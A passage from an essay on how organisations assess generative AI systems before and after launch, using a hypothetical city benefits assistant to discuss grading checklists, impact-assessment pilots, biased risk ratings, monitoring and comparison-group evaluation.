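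The city should therefore break down what a resident needs to know into a list of items for graders to check. Suppose the assistant writes, "You appear to qualify. The income limit is 2,100 euros a month." A grader who checks only those two claims will find nothing wrong, but one whose list includes "says that the resident still has to apply" will notice the omission. In the field trial, this omission left some residents waiting for a benefit they had never claimed.

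### When the weights keep moving

When several groups have a stake in the same answer, a single score hides how much weight each group received. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had AI judges score travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They rewrote each plan many times without changing its substance, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order, so a consistent judge would have given every version the same score.

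When Gemini 3 Flash gave medium and good plans a single overall score, the variance between versions was 3.5 times as large for eight travellers as for two. The ratio was only 1.2 when the model scored each traveller's satisfaction separately and a formula weighted everyone equally. Some of the instability returned when the model chose the weights as it went along. For two travellers, however, the single score was more stable, so the benefit of scoring travellers separately depended on having several interests to balance.

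Because these tasks have no correct answer, the experiment shows greater consistency but can't show greater validity. Equal weights, for example, stay the same even when they are unjust. Still, if a panel's concern for second-language writers varies with the order of the agenda, that is a problem for the city whatever the right weight is, and fixing the weights beforehand would remove it.

### Deciding what to split

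Splitting a judgement into parts helps most when the whole is too complicated to keep in mind and each part has its own standard. It is also safer when the parts add up to the whole. They do in the query study, because the system cuts each query into blocks that reassemble into exactly the original, and if every block meets its matching requirement, the query must be correct. An assessment of an AI system has no such guarantee. For example, a grader who checked only accuracy, clarity and courtesy would have passed the answer that told a resident to ask her violent husband for his payslips.

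Checking the whole as well as the parts can catch more errors. In the query study, rejecting a query if either the blocks or the whole looked wrong caught 110 errors instead of 97, with one or two more false alarms. The city could have graders complete the separate checks first, then read each conversation in full and ask what the resident would probably do next. The order matters if Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony are right that early impressions persist.

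It should also avoid splitting the judgement too finely. A grading sheet with forty items would give graders forty chances to find fault with a good answer and would distract them from the conversation. A few items that correspond to ways a resident can come to harm are probably enough.

### Comparing whole assessments

None of these experiments compares structured with unstructured assessment of whole generative AI systems and then follows the systems to see which verdicts were right. Someone may have run such a trial, but until one is found, the case for structure in AI assessment depends on evidence from hiring, forecasting and small tasks with known answers.

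A trial of this kind would need to be large. If structured assessments correlated 0.44 with later outcomes and unstructured ones 0.28, the gap Kuncel and colleagues found between rules and intuition for job performance, researchers would need about 460 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to launch some systems that the assessors wanted to reject, to count wrongful rejections. That would be hard to justify for a service that can cause people to lose their rent support, though a silent trial, in which only caseworkers see the answers, would avoid most of the harm.

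## What happens when organisations use these procedures?

There is a fair amount of field evidence that organisations can complete these assessments, much less that the assessments change decisions, and almost none on whether the forecasts hold. The city could fill in every template, run every test and still launch the assistant exactly as planned. The assessment changes a decision only if it leads the city to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as having a caseworker read every refusal. The city would find out only after launch whether its forecasts were right, for example that this check would leave 6 wrongful refusals a month.

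### Trials with volunteers

Open Loop, a policy programme that Facebook started and supported, ran an early trial in late 2020. Andrade and Kontschieder (2021), in *AI Impact Assessment*, report that the organisers selected ten willing European AI companies, and each company chose which of its products to assess. One chose software that estimates the fraud risk of people opening bank accounts, and another chose an app that swaps faces in videos. Over four weeks, the companies read a draft law, simulated the risk assessment it required, and then received a playbook with detailed steps and examples of harms. Two companies took part only in the first week, so at most eight completed the exercise.

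Most companies listed faults in how their product worked, such as biased data, but overlooked wider effects, such as people relying on it too much. They also fell short on two of the four steps, both of which weigh heavily in a launch decision: rating how serious each risk was and judging how much risk remained after their safeguards. After reading the playbook, every participant who gave feedback said they would change their assessment.

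Andrade and Kontschieder conclude that the trial clearly showed the framework's value. I think it showed that companies can do part of the work and want more guidance. No launch depended on the simulation, and the organisers had promised not to judge anyone's product. Facebook also had an interest in the result, because it had proposed this kind of self-assessment as an alternative to prior checks by regulators or outside auditors.

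Between September and November 2024, staff from 21 Australian government agencies volunteered to try a draft impact assessment, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. Almost two-thirds of survey respondents said it helped them identify risks that their existing processes would have missed. This is encouraging, but it is the respondents' own opinion, and the agency warns that the set of responses was small and incomplete.

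Most of the agencies tried the tool on simple, low-risk uses, and only a few assessed a system already in service. If officers rated every risk as low, they could stop after three of the eleven sections, provided an executive approved. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the longer assessment that a housing-benefit assistant would need.

Rating the risks was a common difficulty, mentioned in 43% of survey responses about challenging sections. Under the draft, officers had to rate each risk as if their safeguards were already in place, so they had to guess both how large the risk was and how well the safeguards would work. The agency recommended rating inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards) instead, which is the first step in the guidance described earlier.

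Singapore's pilot launched in February 2025 and released its findings in May, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. It paired 17 organisations that used real generative AI applications with 16 specialist firms, which tested those applications. Some paired up themselves, and the foundation matched others. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that almost all the applications were already in use, mostly with people checking their work. The pilot is therefore poor evidence on whether a bad test result would stop a launch. The participants were also probably more confident in their products than most organisations, because they let outsiders test them for published case studies.

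The pilot's lessons were mainly about how to test. The organisers found that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results (EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*). They also produced a testing starter kit, which at first covered hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). A city that tested only for those four risks could miss the assistant's higher error rate for second-language writers.

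### When did an assessment change a decision?

The clearest account of a changed decision comes from San José, California, though the system there recognised objects in images and did not generate content. The city had mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle to train software to detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents, and vehicles that people lived in. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe the assessment that their team at the research institute Data & Society ran with community organisations during the pilot. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing.

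Then *The Guardian* published a front-page story that raised many of the same concerns. After a public outcry, the city dropped the plan to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety instead. Young and Kneese credit the newspaper with getting the city to act. But road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment, so the assessment may have influenced that choice. This is one case, chosen and reported by the people who ran the assessment, and nobody can know what the city would have done without the story.

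Companies describe a different kind of influence. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) is based on a workshop, other meetings and interviews in which the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, consulted more than 60 companies. Many were its own members, who probably take privacy more seriously than the average company. The companies spoke anonymously, which may have made them more candid but prevents anyone from checking their accounts. Berrick mostly reports that "many" or "some" companies do something, without giving counts.

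Some companies send high-risk uses to a committee, and senior figures, sometimes including the chief executive, may decide whether they go ahead. But when risk managers call a use very risky, leaders may resist and ask them to concentrate on managing the risk. In such a company, an assessment can lead to better safeguards but is unlikely to stop a launch. Many companies also struggle to tell whether their safeguards have made a risk acceptable, partly because test results may not hold in ordinary use.

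### Why assessments tend to find acceptable risks

Berrick reports that the team leading an AI project usually fills in the questionnaire, sometimes with help from other departments. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that such a team has strong reasons to describe risks as manageable, because a high rating can delay the launch or require more spending on safeguards. The Australian draft created a similar incentive, since an officer who rated every risk as low did not have to complete eight further sections.

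A deadline can affect the result of an assessment even if nobody lies. Suppose a city's project manager must rate wrongful refusals as either "possible" or "unlikely", and only "possible" triggers a full review. Either rating is defensible before the system is tested, so a manager with a deadline will probably choose "unlikely". If every department does the same, the city's records will contain many systems rated just below the threshold for review and few just above it. An auditor could look for that pattern without reassessing any of the systems.

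Hiring an outside assessor removes some of this pressure but creates a conflict of interest. In Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators of powerful AI models have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". The remark is second-hand, but these evaluators do depend on the companies they assess for contracts and access. A city could reduce this conflict by having its audit office choose and pay the assessor.

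Some information never reaches the assessors. Suppliers may withhold details of a model for commercial reasons, or may send a salesperson or lawyer who can't answer technical questions. Companies may examine well-known suppliers less closely. Many companies use the assessments to look for risks to the business, such as the loss of intellectual property, as well as risks to other people. Wrongful refusals save the city money, so a review of business risks could easily leave them out.

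People affected by a system can supply some of the knowledge that other assessors lack. In one pilot project of Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, community members tested a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence by trying to make it fail. Testers with experience of such violence would have been much more likely than a benefits specialist to object when the city's assistant told a woman to ask her violent husband for his payslips.

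### How doubts disappear on the way to the top

Even a frank assessment can lose its warnings before it reaches the person who decides. Murphy and Matthews argue that technical teams struggle to explain their findings to executives, who often can't judge technical claims for themselves. The city's field trial could go through these versions:

1. The tester writes that the assistant wrongly refused 2 of 60 second-language writers, that the true rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 11.4%, and that the trial was too small to settle the question.
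2. The project manager writes that the error rate for second-language writers is 3.3%, slightly above the 3% limit.
3. The slide for the city's chief executive has an amber light and the words "minor language issue, fix under way".

Although each version is a fair summary of the one before, the executive sees a small, known problem, while the tester reported that it could be nearly four times the limit. Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers. The city could also require any unresolved finding about a serious harm to appear in the tester's own words, with its range, on the page the executive signs.

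### Replacing ratings with observable facts

Murphy and Matthews would base the ratings on questions with checkable answers, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how often biased results have occurred before, rather than asking how likely a biased result is. They list 64 of these factors in seven categories, including data, security and suppliers. Some relate to the likelihood of a harm and others to its impact.

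As a rule of thumb, each rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for every relevant factor, on a scale that ends at 5. For a leak of sensitive data, a large number of users, very sensitive data and very valuable data would give an impact of at least 4. The ratings can then go into a formula:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

This would help with the slide problem, because an executive could ask to see the evidence for each factor. It would also be harder to write "unlikely" based only on an impression. But a manager could still lower the score by raising the rating for controls. If wrongful refusals have a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, controls rated 2 give a score of 12 and controls rated 4 give a score of 4. Controls rated 5 reduce any risk to zero. The 64 factors break down only likelihood and impact, so the city would need a separate rule for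 controls, such as counting a caseworker check only after it has been tested with planted errors.

The rule of thumb also gives every factor the same weight, and someone still has to decide what counts as "very sensitive". Murphy and Matthews accept that some judgement will remain and that organisations have yet to test whether the method improves their assessments or reduces incidents. They base their account of the problem on research into human judgement and past failures, not on a comparison of a sample of AI risk ratings with later events, so it is unknown how often such ratings are too low.

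### Is a weak assessment better than none?

The main argument for keeping a flawed procedure is that it leaves a record. Bogucka and colleagues list record-keeping among the purposes of impact assessments, because documented decisions can help people learn and improve later rules. Murphy and Matthews add that an organisation can compare old assessments with what happened and refine its methods, which is difficult if no one wrote the reasoning down.

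I find this persuasive for records specific enough to be proved wrong. If the city wrote "at most 6 wrongful refusals a month, because caseworkers will catch the rest", an auditor could later show that the figure was 18, whereas almost any outcome would be consistent with "wrongful refusal: low, mitigations in place". Andrade and Kontschieder recommend that organisations also record why they chose some safeguards over others and why they accepted the remaining risk. A later reader could then see whether the city had considered a caseworker check and rejected it as too expensive.

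The record also has to reach people who have a reason to check it. San José's staff thought that an assessment carried out in public, or published earlier, could have addressed some of the concerns in the newspaper story. A weak, unpublished assessment may even do harm if officials treat its existence as proof that the system is safe.

### Checking the forecasts after release

To check its forecasts, the city would need incident records, complaints and repeated tests, because each can reveal problems that the others miss. An incident record should include the assistant's version, its exact answer, who was affected, how the city found out and what the assessment had predicted.

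Complaints would overrepresent wrongful approvals, because residents eventually discover those but usually don't discover wrongful refusals. If the city relied on complaints, it might make the assistant stricter, which would cause more wrongful refusals.

The planned review of 100 conversations a week is too small to make up for this. About 40 of them would come from eligible residents, or roughly 170 a month. If the assistant wrongly refused 1% of eligible residents, reviewers would find fewer than two cases a month on average, and none in almost one month in five. Reviewing only refusals would be more efficient. If the assistant refused 1,000 people a month, 20 of them wrongly, a random sample of 300 refusals would include about six of those errors.

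The city should also repeat its stored questions on a schedule, even if it has changed nothing, and add new questions when the benefit rules change. If the old questions still get correct answers but the error rate on residents' questions rises, residents are probably asking about something the test doesn't cover.

### The missing comparison group

These checks would show whether the city's forecasts were right, but not whether the assessment had made the assistant safer. The error rate might have fallen anyway because the supplier released a better model. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST (Lane, 2026), discusses the same problem for published AI standards. It finds no shared method for measuring their impact on innovation and trust, and proposes comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the standard.

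Suppose that ten cities adopt a structured assessment, ten others don't, and auditors measure wrongful refusals in all twenty in the same way:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that adopted it | 3.0% | 1.8% | −1.2 points |
| Cities that did not | 3.4% | 2.6% | −0.8 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall of 1.2 points to the assessment. Comparing the two groups only in the second year would attribute 0.8 points to it. The better estimate subtracts the comparison group's fall from the assessed group's, which leaves 0.4 points. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the assessment.

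That assumption can easily fail when organisations choose for themselves. Lane warns that organisations that take part in developing voluntary standards may differ systematically from those that don't. The cities that adopt an assessment may also be the ones that hire more caseworkers that year. They may also look harder for errors and so record more of them, which would make the assessment seem harmful. The same auditors would therefore have to measure both groups, starting before anyone adopts the procedure.

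Lane also mentions comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. This comparison could be misleading for a scheme like Australia's draft, in which officers chose the ratings themselves and a rating of medium, but not low, led to a longer assessment. If some officers rated a risk as low to avoid the extra work, the systems just below the line would differ from those just above it in ways that the records don't show.

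Making assessments compulsory avoids the bias that comes from studying only volunteers, but it leaves no comparison group. Johnson and Heidari note that all Canadian executive agencies must complete the government's assessment for any AI system they propose, so no similar Canadian agency goes without one. A government planning a new requirement could introduce it in stages and draw lots to decide which agencies start first. The agencies still waiting would serve as the comparison group for a year or two.
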